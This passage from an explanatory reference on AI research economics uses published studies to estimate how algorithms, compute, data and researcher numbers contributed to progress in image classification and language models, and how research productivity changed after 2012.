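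Universities still produce most AI research papers, with 68 percent of those whose authors' institutions were known in 2024, compared with 11 percent from companies. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 6 in 2024, although their share of leading models kept growing. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Counting papers therefore misses more and more of the research behind the leading systems.

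Access to computing power probably explains much of the split. In 2012 a university group could easily afford AlexNet's two graphics cards, but very few could afford the thousands of processors that leading models needed by 2024. Stanford HAI compares the roughly $20.4 billion that the US government awarded in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024 with the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. This comparison overstates the gap in research funding, because the private investment pays for whole businesses. Even so, a researcher at a leading company can run experiments that a professor can't, so the two contribute different amounts of research input even if they work the same hours, and a count of people doesn't measure that difference.

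### Newcomers and people who changed subject

More research on neural networks could come from new people or from existing researchers who dropped other subjects. To study the second group, Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, identified 5,359 scientists who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, between 2003 and 2012. They then tracked these scientists' papers at the two conferences up to 2022.

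For each scientist and year, Bao and Li measured how similar the text of the new papers was to that of the scientist's earlier papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A low score means the scientist had changed subject or method. They compared this score with the number of papers the scientist published that year and with the papers' citation rank among papers from the same conference and year. Their statistical model compares each scientist with the same person in other years and adjusts for previous success and for the number and standing of co-authors.

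Before 2013, staying with the same subject made no measurable difference to a scientist's citation rank. After that, papers that were 10 points more similar to the author's earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower. Scientists whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25 to 50 percent gained the most in rank, more than those who started afresh. Scientists who had published a lot the year before, large teams, and long-standing teams were less likely to change direction.

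After 2013, scientists who stayed closer to their old work published more, by about 0.3 papers a year for each 10 points of similarity. Bao and Li think this was mainly because people who switched subjects needed time to learn new methods. Some of the field's extra effort after 2012 therefore went into retraining and produced little at first.

The link with citations is weak, as the model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank, and a higher rank may reflect a fashionable topic as much as better research. The similarity score can also be calculated only for scientists who kept publishing at the two conferences, so the main results cover only about half of the original group. They exclude scientists who left, perhaps because nobody wanted their kind of work any more.

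Few of the scientists in Bao and Li's data seem to have worked on deep learning at the start. When its supporters founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013, only 65 of the 5,359 scientists submitted a paper, but these 65 accounted for two thirds of all submissions and 77 percent of the accepted papers. By 2025 NeurIPS needed 21,921 technical reviewers, four times as many as the number of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the whole decade before the boom. Most of today's researchers must therefore be newcomers to these conferences.

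Newcomers did not rush into the field right after AlexNet. Bao and Li find that the share of authors who had never published at NeurIPS or ICML before was not significantly higher in the first few years after 2013 than in other years. A steady share still means more newcomers when a conference grows, but the conferences were growing slowly then. Many of these first-time authors may also have been experienced researchers from computer vision or statistics.

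In the first years of the boom, much of the extra work on neural networks probably came from people already doing related research. Nearly all of computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. Effort in deep learning rose much faster than total effort in machine learning, because researchers who switched were already counted in the total.

### Did benchmarks make it easier to join?

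AI absorbed many newcomers quickly, which few fields could have done. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) attribute this to benchmarks, the shared datasets and scores that researchers use to compare their programs. Their history of AI draws on interviews, archives and computational analysis.

In their account, AI researchers before the late 1980s had generous government grants, little supervision and many competing theories of intelligence. They disagreed about what counted as progress, and funders lost patience when the projects failed to deliver. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable tasks with military or commercial uses. Researchers no longer had to agree on a theory, because progress now meant predicting the test answers more accurately.

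Benchmarks make the field much easier to join. A physicist who wants to work on image recognition can download ImageNet, train a network and find out the same week whether it beats the best published result. They don't need to know the history of computer vision or persuade its leading figures that the approach is interesting. In the Jones equation, benchmarks should raise λ, because an extra researcher becomes useful sooner and knows which results are already out of date.

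Koch and Peterson think this speed had drawbacks. A benchmark measures accuracy but not other qualities, such as how much electricity a program uses or whether anyone can understand how it reaches its answers. An unfamiliar approach usually scores badly at first, so researchers have little reason to pursue it. They argue that the field has become a monoculture devoted to ever-larger deep learning models, and that companies with the data and computing power to build them have reinforced it. Such crowding, which Lu and colleagues also describe, would eventually lower λ.

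The benefit is easier to demonstrate than the harm, since nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have achieved. Benchmarks can also help a neglected approach if it is already good enough to win, as they once helped neural networks. Vision reviewers had been able to dismiss neural networks, but AlexNet's 10-point lead on ImageNet was too large to dispute.

Benchmarks don't explain why researchers entered the field when they did. Speech recognition had official evaluations in the 1990s and translation had annual contests by 2007, but neither led to a comparable surge. Benchmarks probably made the field easier to enter once AlexNet had given people a reason to. Koch and Peterson also claim that deep learning took over because of large datasets and computing power rather than any major intellectual advance. That is hard to reconcile with the gains from dropout in image recognition and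 from attention in translation.

### Did the extra effort speed up progress?

The surge in effort came too late to cause the first jump. Three people built AlexNet, and three others produced the 2011 result in speech recognition. NeurIPS submissions grew by 11 percent a year between 2006 and 2011, up from 5 percent in the five years before, but this change was modest compared with what came later.

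Growth in research effort also doesn't explain the fast progress in image recognition from 2012 to 2015 well. On a logarithmic scale, the ImageNet error rate fell about six times as fast in those years as between 2010 and 2011, or twice as fast if we use Xerox's score for 2010 instead of NEC's. Submissions rose by only 32 percent between 2012 and 2015. Even if λ is 1, so that a third more researchers make progress a third faster, that increase is much too small to explain either figure. Attendance grew enough by 2015 to account for a doubling of speed, but in 2013 it was only 19 percent higher than the year before, and by then the fast progress was well under way.

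Many vision researchers switched to neural networks in 2013 because AlexNet had won. Their effort probably sped up the improvements that followed, and a supporter of the research-input explanation could argue that total head count is the wrong measure because it misses this shift. But the shift was a result of the breakthrough, at least at first.

After 2015 the order of events fits better, since the workforce was growing by more than a third each year. But progress on ImageNet slowed, even after allowing for wrong labels. Many of the new researchers worked on other problems, such as translation and games, so this one benchmark doesn't measure how much they achieved overall.

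The added researchers may also have prevented a sharper slowdown, since the Jones equation predicts that a field using up its easy ideas will see steady or slowing progress even as it hires rapidly. We can't say how much of the later progress depended on them without knowing what would have happened with fewer people.

Statistics can't easily settle this, because people choose to work where progress looks easy. The invented field from the start of this reference shows the problem. It has 100 researchers, progress of 10 percent a year and a λ of 1/2. A discovery doubles θ, which raises growth to 20 percent. Word gets around and another 100 people join, which raises it further:

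0.08 × 1/4 × √200 ≈ 28%

The new researchers raised growth from 20 to 28 percent, and the discovery that attracted them raised it further, to 56 percent. An analyst who doesn't know about the discovery sees only that the number of researchers doubled and progress became 2.8 times as fast. Since 2.8 is about 2^1.5, the analyst concludes that λ is 1.5, three times its true value, and that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress.

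The error can also go the other way. If people keep joining the field after the best ideas have been found, perhaps because they started their doctorates when it looked more promising, effort rises while progress slows. The same analyst would then conclude that extra researchers achieve nothing or even slow progress.

To avoid both errors, we need cases where effort changed for reasons unrelated to how easy progress was. The closest example in these fields is the end of DARPA's speech programme. After it ended, the record of falling error rates on telephone speech has a gap until 2011. If the programme ended for political or budgetary reasons, the gap suggests that effort mattered a good deal. But funders also stop paying when they expect little more progress, and there is little data from those years.

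## How much of the later progress in image classification came from algorithms, compute and data?

From AlexNet to the best image classifiers of 2022, better algorithms and more training compute each contributed roughly 45 percent of the improvement, and larger datasets contributed about 10 percent. These shares come from a statistical model of 124 networks and are very uncertain. The same model implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 25 months. Experiments with language models also suggest that the contributions of algorithms and compute can't be cleanly separated, because some new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

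### An example with two methods

Economists use growth accounting to divide a country's growth among more workers, more machines and better technology. The same method can divide progress in image classification among more compute, more photographs and better algorithms.

Suppose an old method reaches 60 percent accuracy with 100 units of training compute, and a new method reaches the same accuracy with 25. That saving is algorithmic progress, and A has risen fourfold. If developers then raise the new method's accuracy by giving it more compute, the gain comes from scaling. The table shows both methods with two amounts of compute.

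| | 100 units of compute | 400 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 66% |
| New method | 66% | 70% |

Moving from the old method with 100 units of compute to the new method with 400 adds 10 points. If the method changes first, it accounts for 6 points and compute for 4. If compute rises first, compute accounts for 6 and the method for 4. The usual solution is to average over every possible order, which gives each 5 points. This average is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory.

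### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) avoided the problem of order by holding accuracy fixed. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match the 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same years, the original pace of Moore's law would have made computing 11 times more efficient.

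The table shows how many times fewer passes through the photographs each network needed than AlexNet, and how many times less compute each pass took. Multiplying the two gives the total saving in compute.

| Network | Fewer passes | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
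| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet but learned in far fewer passes. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold in the first two years and another tenfold in the next five, so it improved somewhat more slowly after 2014.

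The 44-fold gain depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for every network except AlexNet, and this change often increased the measured saving by a factor of two to four. Other choices made the gain look smaller. Designers had tuned the later networks for higher accuracy than AlexNet's, and shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient.

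The same method gives similar results for a harder target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50 fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months. The compute needed for translation fell much faster. Three years after Sutskever and colleagues' 2014 system, a transformer matched its score with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. This suggests that translation kept up its faster pace after the switch to neural networks, at least until 2017, which BLEU scores had left unclear.

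Counting operations leaves out some of the savings in training costs. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of each chip contributed to the drop, along with better algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with OpenAI's estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms had become 25 times as efficient by then, so matching the largest runs with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 20 percent of that increase. If compute grew 2,000-fold, as the slower trend of Sevilla and colleagues implies, the share from algorithms rises to 30 percent.

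### A statistical model of 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not retrain any networks. They collected the published accuracy, compute and number of training photographs for 124 ImageNet networks, taking at most three from each paper, and fitted an equation to them. Apart from random noise, it is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)
C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)
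D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(photographs)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and accuracy means top-1 accuracy. Compute and photographs are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation gives AlexNet an accuracy of 61 percent, close to its actual 63 percent.

Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either input limits accuracy. A network with unlimited compute but few photographs cannot exceed an accuracy of σ(D). When both terms are close to 1, the error rate is roughly a constant divided by a power of compute, plus another constant divided by a power of the number of photographs. Researchers have found this same form in experiments on how networks improve with size. The two constants shrink each year as algorithms improve.

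In the second line, a year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C, while doubling compute adds 0.154 × log 2, or 0.107. A year of algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the networks and got an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

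The estimated yearly gain in data efficiency is small and could be zero, so it isn't clear that researchers learned to get more out of the same photographs. Algorithms that save compute explain 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as algorithms that save data.

The next table gives the Shapley values for several pairs of networks. BiT-L is a large residual network, and ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large transformers for images.

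| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarises the results by attributing 45 percent of the progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data. Data contributed nothing to the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, because both networks were trained on the same 1.28 million photographs.

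The equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year. Their share of progress is largest in the early years and falls in later comparisons only because compute and data grew faster, so the table can't show whether good ideas became rarer. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too sparse, especially in the early years, to show whether the pace changed.

The equation's estimate for algorithms is also a remainder. It includes all improvement over time that compute and photographs don't explain, such as gains from more careful tuning. Erdil and Besiroglu had so little data to fit the equation to that they had to build in prior assumptions to keep the estimates for training data realistic.

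### Why the estimates differ

If the compute needed halves every nine months, it falls about 650-fold over seven years, far more than the 44-fold fall Hernandez and Brown found. The two estimates are statistically compatible, because Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's range of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu still suggest two reasons for the gap, but neither is very convincing.

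They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need vastly more to reach a hard one, so the measured saving is larger for harder targets. This is true at the extreme, where the halving time in their own model falls to 0.7 months for a target of 88 percent accuracy. But it is 7.7 months at 60 percent, roughly AlexNet's level, and still 6.7 months at 80 percent. Hernandez and Brown's rate also hardly changed when they used ResNet-50's accuracy as the target. The choice of target therefore can't explain most of the gap.

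They also suggest that retraining old networks with modern software hides improvements in that software. However, both studies measure compute mainly by counting operations. A faster software library performs the same operations in less time, so it should make little difference to either count.

The choice of networks and training methods may matter more. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with nearly the same settings, which removes much of the benefit of newer training recipes. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results, which include that benefit. Wightman and colleagues' work on ResNet-50 shows that it can be large. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded networks designed by automated search, which should rule out EfficientNet, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's study.

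A simpler regression gives a rate between the two. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compares the error rates of published ImageNet networks with their compute. The 2022 revision estimates that three years of better algorithms are worth a tenfold increase in compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given error rate halves about every 11 months. This is only partly independent support, because Erdil and Besiroglu built their dataset from an earlier version of Thompson and colleagues' dataset.

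### What does it mean that compute explains 71 percent?

Thompson and colleagues found that differences in compute explain 71 percent of the variance in ImageNet error rates across 80 networks, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that halving the error rate takes about 5,000 times as much compute, with a range of 1,500 to 17,500.

Not all of the 71 percent can be attributed to compute, because newer networks tend to use better algorithms as well as more compute, and a regression on compute alone can't separate the two effects. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication, the explained share rose to 82 percent and the estimated effect of compute fell by a fifth. The result also depends on the sample, since the explained share was 43 percent in the 2020 version of the paper.

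The fitted line predicts a top-1 error rate of about 23 percent for a network with AlexNet's compute. AlexNet's actual rate was 37 percent, and most of the difference is presumably due to better algorithms in the newer networks that make up most of the sample.

### A capital-intensive kind of research

Compute is also an input to research, like a laboratory's equipment. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated its importance using an equation related to the Jones equation, with separate exponents for compute and researchers. Their data covered 151 image classification and object detection models published between 2012 and 2021.

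The study measured each model's progress as its improvement over the earlier models that researchers at the time used for comparison. Research teams differ in skill as well as size, so the study also measured each team's human capital, using a number from inside a neural network. That network was trained on author records for 49,251 machine learning papers to predict how many citations a paper would receive and how prestigious its journal or conference would be.

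With both tasks combined, the exponent is 0.145 for compute and 0.278 for human capital. Doubling a project's compute therefore goes with about 11 percent faster progress, and doubling its human capital with about 21 percent. In a competitive market, an organisation that spent its budget efficiently would divide it in proportion to the exponents:

computing's share = 0.145 ÷ (0.145 + 0.278) ≈ 34%

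The share ranges from 29 to 44 percent across versions of the estimate. American universities generally spend less than 20 percent of their research budgets on equipment, even in the most equipment-heavy sciences, and about 6 percent across science and engineering as a whole. The gap is large, although it compares an ideal budget with actual ones.

If this is right, counting researchers misses much of the growth in research input. Training compute grew about fourfold a year after 2012, while NeurIPS submissions grew 23 percent a year. With these exponents, the growth in compute would speed up progress by 22 percent a year and the growth in researchers by only 6 percent. These estimates are rough at best, because the exponents describe single projects and submissions are a poor measure of human capital.

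A more serious problem with treating the exponent for compute as a return to research is that the estimate mixes the gains from scaling with the help that compute gives researchers in finding better algorithms. Besiroglu and colleagues measure the compute used to train the published model and count any gain in its accuracy as technological progress, so training an old design for longer would count as progress if it raised accuracy. The estimate also omits most of the experiments that lead up to a published model, where compute would mainly help researchers find better algorithms.

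### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran small experiments to try to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

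They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, and with transformers that lacked particular later improvements. At small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains from each change gives 21.7 times, so the improvements overlapped, as they did in Mishkin and colleagues' tests on images. Including published estimates for changes outside this comparison, such as better training text, raised the total to about 76-fold, which is less than half of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

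Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the models and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a lower level, which takes a larger training run. The improvements made to transformers after 2017 helped by about the same proportion at every model size tested.

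They extended these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10²² operations.

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 scale | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | No |
| All together | 3,360 times | |

The two gains that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimated 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain, though that estimate may be too high.

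This is good evidence that scale matters, but the exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, less than half as many as AlexNet, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extrapolated to 10²² operations. In the version they presented at ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning at each size.

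If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithms would have improved more slowly had compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the gain at fixed compute would have come from the switch to transformers.

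The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of increasingly large transformers improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, but its advantage over the LSTM grows as the models get larger.

### Does scale matter in the same way for images?

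If some algorithmic improvements help only in large networks, Erdil and Besiroglu's equation overstates the independent contribution of algorithms. In the equation, a year of progress adds the same amount to C at any level of compute. Compute grew over the same years, so gains from a design that needed the extra compute would still show up as progress over time. Some of the 45 percent credited to algorithms would then belong to algorithms and compute jointly.

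Several results from image recognition suggest that how much an algorithm helps depends partly on scale. Residual connections barely helped in shallower networks. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that a miniature image transformer performed poorly when Karpathy tried it with the compute of LeCun's 1989 network, although large image transformers have done very well. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, a version of Oxford's VGG network needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher.

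But scale can't explain all the progress in image recognition, because Hernandez and Brown found their 44-fold efficiency gain in small training runs. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and EfficientNet matched its performance with roughly 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at that scale, language models became only about 20 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so image classification gained about twice as much in seven years as language modelling did in eleven.

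Scale could also help explain why Erdil and Besiroglu, who looked at networks at their full published size, found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. The similar rate of progress at ResNet-50's accuracy counts against this, though it covers only four years. None of these studies trained old and new image classifiers over a wide range of compute to see whether the saving grows, as Gundlach and colleagues did for language models. Until someone does, the equal shares for algorithms and compute are best read as a description of what happened, since they are a poor guide to what either would have achieved alone.

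### The transition is missing from the accounts

Every estimate for image classification here starts with AlexNet, so none includes the gain from replacing hand-designed features with a neural network, which may have been larger than any later gain. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this omission and did not try to calculate how much compute the older systems would have needed to match AlexNet. They suggest, however, that the first system to achieve something new might represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. If AlexNet represented a 100-fold gain, the total gain up to 2019 would be 4,400-fold, and AlexNet would account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

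There may be no single correct way to divide the credit among algorithms, compute and data. In the 2020 version of their paper, Thompson and colleagues simulated a problem in which 10 of 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model limited to ten variables chosen by an expert, nine of them correct, learned quickly from a few examples and then stopped improving. A model that considered all 1,000 did worse at first but overtook it as the number of examples grew.

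Hand-designed features resemble the expert's choice. At low accuracy they may have needed less compute than a neural network, so switching would have looked like a step backwards. At AlexNet's accuracy they may have needed many times more, and beyond some level of accuracy no amount of compute would have been enough. The size of the jump in A in 2012 therefore depends on the accuracy at which we measure it. We can use data that begin with AlexNet to estimate how quickly research productivity fell after the transition, but not how much it rose in 2012.

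## How quickly did research productivity fall after the transition?

After 2012, progress per researcher in image recognition fell by about 7 percent a year if we count AI professors, and by 47 percent a year if we count everyone who published on deep learning in computer vision. Both figures assume that algorithms improved at a steady pace. If progress slowed after 2014, as one set of measurements suggests, the fall was 18 to 53 percent a year. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear who counts as a researcher. These figures don't show that research had become a poor investment, because progress per researcher usually falls when a field grows quickly, even if the returns are high.

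### Ten times the effort and no faster progress

Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the statistical model of 124 image classifiers, compared research effort with progress in a 2020 master's thesis. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different people who published on a topic, and progress by improvement in scores on standard tests, with 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of vision authors rose about tenfold, but scores did not improve any faster. Besiroglu found much the same in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

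If ten times as many people produce the same overall rate of progress, each contributes a tenth as much on average. That is a fall of 21 percent a year over ten years, or 14 percent a year over 15. Both rates are well above the 6.8 percent annual fall that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

Part of such a fall can come from the benchmarks used to measure it. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, however good the research is. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) notes that models already get perfect scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Algorithmic efficiency (A) avoids this problem because it is measured at a fixed level of accuracy.

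Researchers may also have moved on to other goals. Clancy considers this objection for corn, where research effort rose 6- to 20-fold while yields kept growing at the same pace. If productivity had stayed constant, the share of research aimed at yields must have fallen by 83 to 95 percent, which Clancy finds hard to believe. In computer vision, the share aimed at the standard tests must have fallen by 90 percent. That is a little easier to believe, because neural networks opened up tasks that few vision researchers had worked on before, such as generating realistic pictures. Some of the tenfold fall in productivity probably reflects researchers moving to these other tasks.

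### An estimate of r for computer vision

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort (r) in computer vision from 2012 to 2022, measuring progress by efficiency instead of test scores. They took the nine-month doubling time for A from the model of 124 networks. For research input, they counted authors whose papers are labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. Dividing the growth of A by the growth in authors gives an r of 1.45.

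They also made a Bayesian estimate of r. They started by assuming a 90 percent probability that r was between 0.03 and 37.5, and the data narrowed that range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. At the median, doubling the number of researchers would eventually make algorithms 2.7 times as efficient.

The two estimates agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on one average growth rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single data point isn't enough to tell whether the Jones equation fits at all. Erdil and colleagues also chose their starting assumptions so that the typical outcome was steady growth in both A and the number of authors, which is the case where simple division works.

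Simple division can give a very inaccurate r, as data from the chess program Stockfish show. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent, so dividing the two rates gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full model to 255 measurements gave 0.83, about a third as much. Nobody has a comparable series for computer vision, so the estimate of 1.45 for that field could be wrong by a similar factor.

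The nine-month doubling time is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months in the original estimate. With the same growth in authors, a doubling time of 4 months would give an r of 3.3 and one of 25 months would give 0.5, a wider range than the published interval for r. The 16-month halving time from retraining old networks would give an r of 0.8.

### From r to a 47 percent fall

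The simple estimate also implies how fast the number of authors grew:

growth of A = ln 2 ÷ 0.75 years = 0.92 a year
growth of authors = 0.92 ÷ 1.45 = 0.64 a year

These are continuous growth rates. A rate of 0.64 multiplies the number of authors by e^0.64, or about 1.89, every year, so the group nearly doubled annually and grew almost 600-fold in a decade. If A grew at a constant rate, progress per author was multiplied each year by

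1 ÷ 1.89 = 0.53

which is a fall of 47 percent a year.

This decline is far steeper than the 14 to 21 percent implied by Besiroglu's thesis, mostly because the two studies count different people. The thesis covers all of computer vision, where the number of authors rose about tenfold. The other study uses the "deep learning" label, which excludes most people who worked on vision before 2012, so its count starts close to zero and counts those who later switched as new researchers.

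The 47 percent figure also doesn't measure how fast algorithms improved, because when A grows at a constant rate, progress per author falls exactly as fast as the number of authors rises. If r had been 5, as in chips, efficiency would have doubled every 2.6 months, and progress per author would still have fallen by 47 percent a year.

Erdil and colleagues made the same estimate for three other kinds of software. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and it is more efficient when it needs fewer trials. SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be made true, and linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the doubling times and the simple estimates of r.

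| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | Growth in authors per year | Fall in progress per author per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% | 37% |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 9% | 8% |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 8% | 7% |

Linear programming and computer vision have almost the same r, but progress per author fell by 7 percent a year in linear programming and 47 percent a year in computer vision, because the number of authors grew faster in computer vision. In the two older fields, the number of authors grew about as fast as research effort did in chips, and productivity fell about as fast as it did in chips.

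So r can be above 1 even as research productivity collapses, but the pace of progress still depends on recruitment. Suppose the number of vision authors had stopped growing in 2022, and that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. After one year, the time for efficiency to double would have risen from 9 months to 15 months, and after five years it would have been more than three years.

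### Who counts as a researcher?

Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one. The table keeps the nine-month doubling time and changes only the group used to measure effort. The figures for US papers come from VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020), which reports that the number rose from roughly 10,000 in 2015 to nearly 25,000 in 2019. The figure for professors comes from *Position* (2025), a critique of AI conferences, which found that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in a decade.

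| Who or what is counted | Growth per year | r | Fall in progress per head or paper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on deep learning in computer vision | 89% | 1.45 | 47% |
| US papers on AI and machine learning | 26% | 4.0 | 20% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 23% | 4.5 | 19% |
| All AI papers in computer science | 9% | 11 | 8% |
| AI professors | 7% | 13 | 7% |

The counts cover slightly different years, but that matters little compared with the ninefold difference in r. A broader count makes the returns to research look higher and research productivity look more stable, even though every row uses the same record of progress.

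The estimate of r also depends on whether we measure effort in people or papers. *Position* reports that AI professors' output per person doubled within a decade, to more than 4.5 papers a year. With twice as many professors each writing twice as many papers, the number of papers rose about fourfold. Measuring effort in papers lowers r from 13 to about 7.

The narrow count is defensible because A measures how efficiently neural networks learn, and someone refining support vector machines in 2011 did little to improve that. When such a person switched to neural networks, the effort that raises A really did increase.

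But the narrow count omits useful work from outside computer vision, such as Adam and the transformer. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe the reverse problem for language models, which use residual connections from computer vision. They argue that including university research would probably raise r for language models, because effort grew more slowly in universities than in the leading companies.

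The narrow count also ignores research on neural networks before 2012, although r depends in the long run on all the research ever done. Suppose that the useful part of this earlier work equalled 20 years of effort at the 2012 level, and that λ is 1. Ten years of 89 percent growth would add about 917 more years' worth, raising the total from 20 to 937, which is about five and a half doublings. Over the same decade A doubled 13.3 times, so

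r = 13.3 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.4

The 20 years are a guess, but any substantial inheritance raises r above 1.45.

A broad count has the opposite fault, because most AI professors have never tried to make image classifiers cheaper to train. We also can't assume that the share who do this work has stayed constant. One remedy is to pair a broad measure of effort with a broad measure of progress. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of progress from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, which gives more weight to benchmarks with more contributions and adds new ones as they appear. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, while the number of AI papers doubled every ten. Treating those papers as effort gives an r of 3.3 to 4, with productivity falling by 7 percent a year. However, the index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so part of its growth doesn't reflect better performance.

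Head counts can also misstate research input if researchers' average ability changes. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as summarised in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that about half of the apparent duplication of work among extra researchers is a fall in average ability, since the most able people tend to enter research first. If that happened in deep learning, the number of authors grew faster than research input, and productivity fell less than the table suggests. But AI's high salaries and prestige may have drawn unusually able people from other subjects, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

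### Adding computing power to the count

The table leaves out the research input that grew fastest. An earlier study of image recognition projects implied that an efficient organisation would spend about 34 percent of its research budget on computing, and the compute used in milestone training runs grew 4.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.46. If experiments grew at the same rate, total input from computing and authors grew by

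0.34 × 1.46 + 0.66 × 0.64 ≈ 0.92 a year

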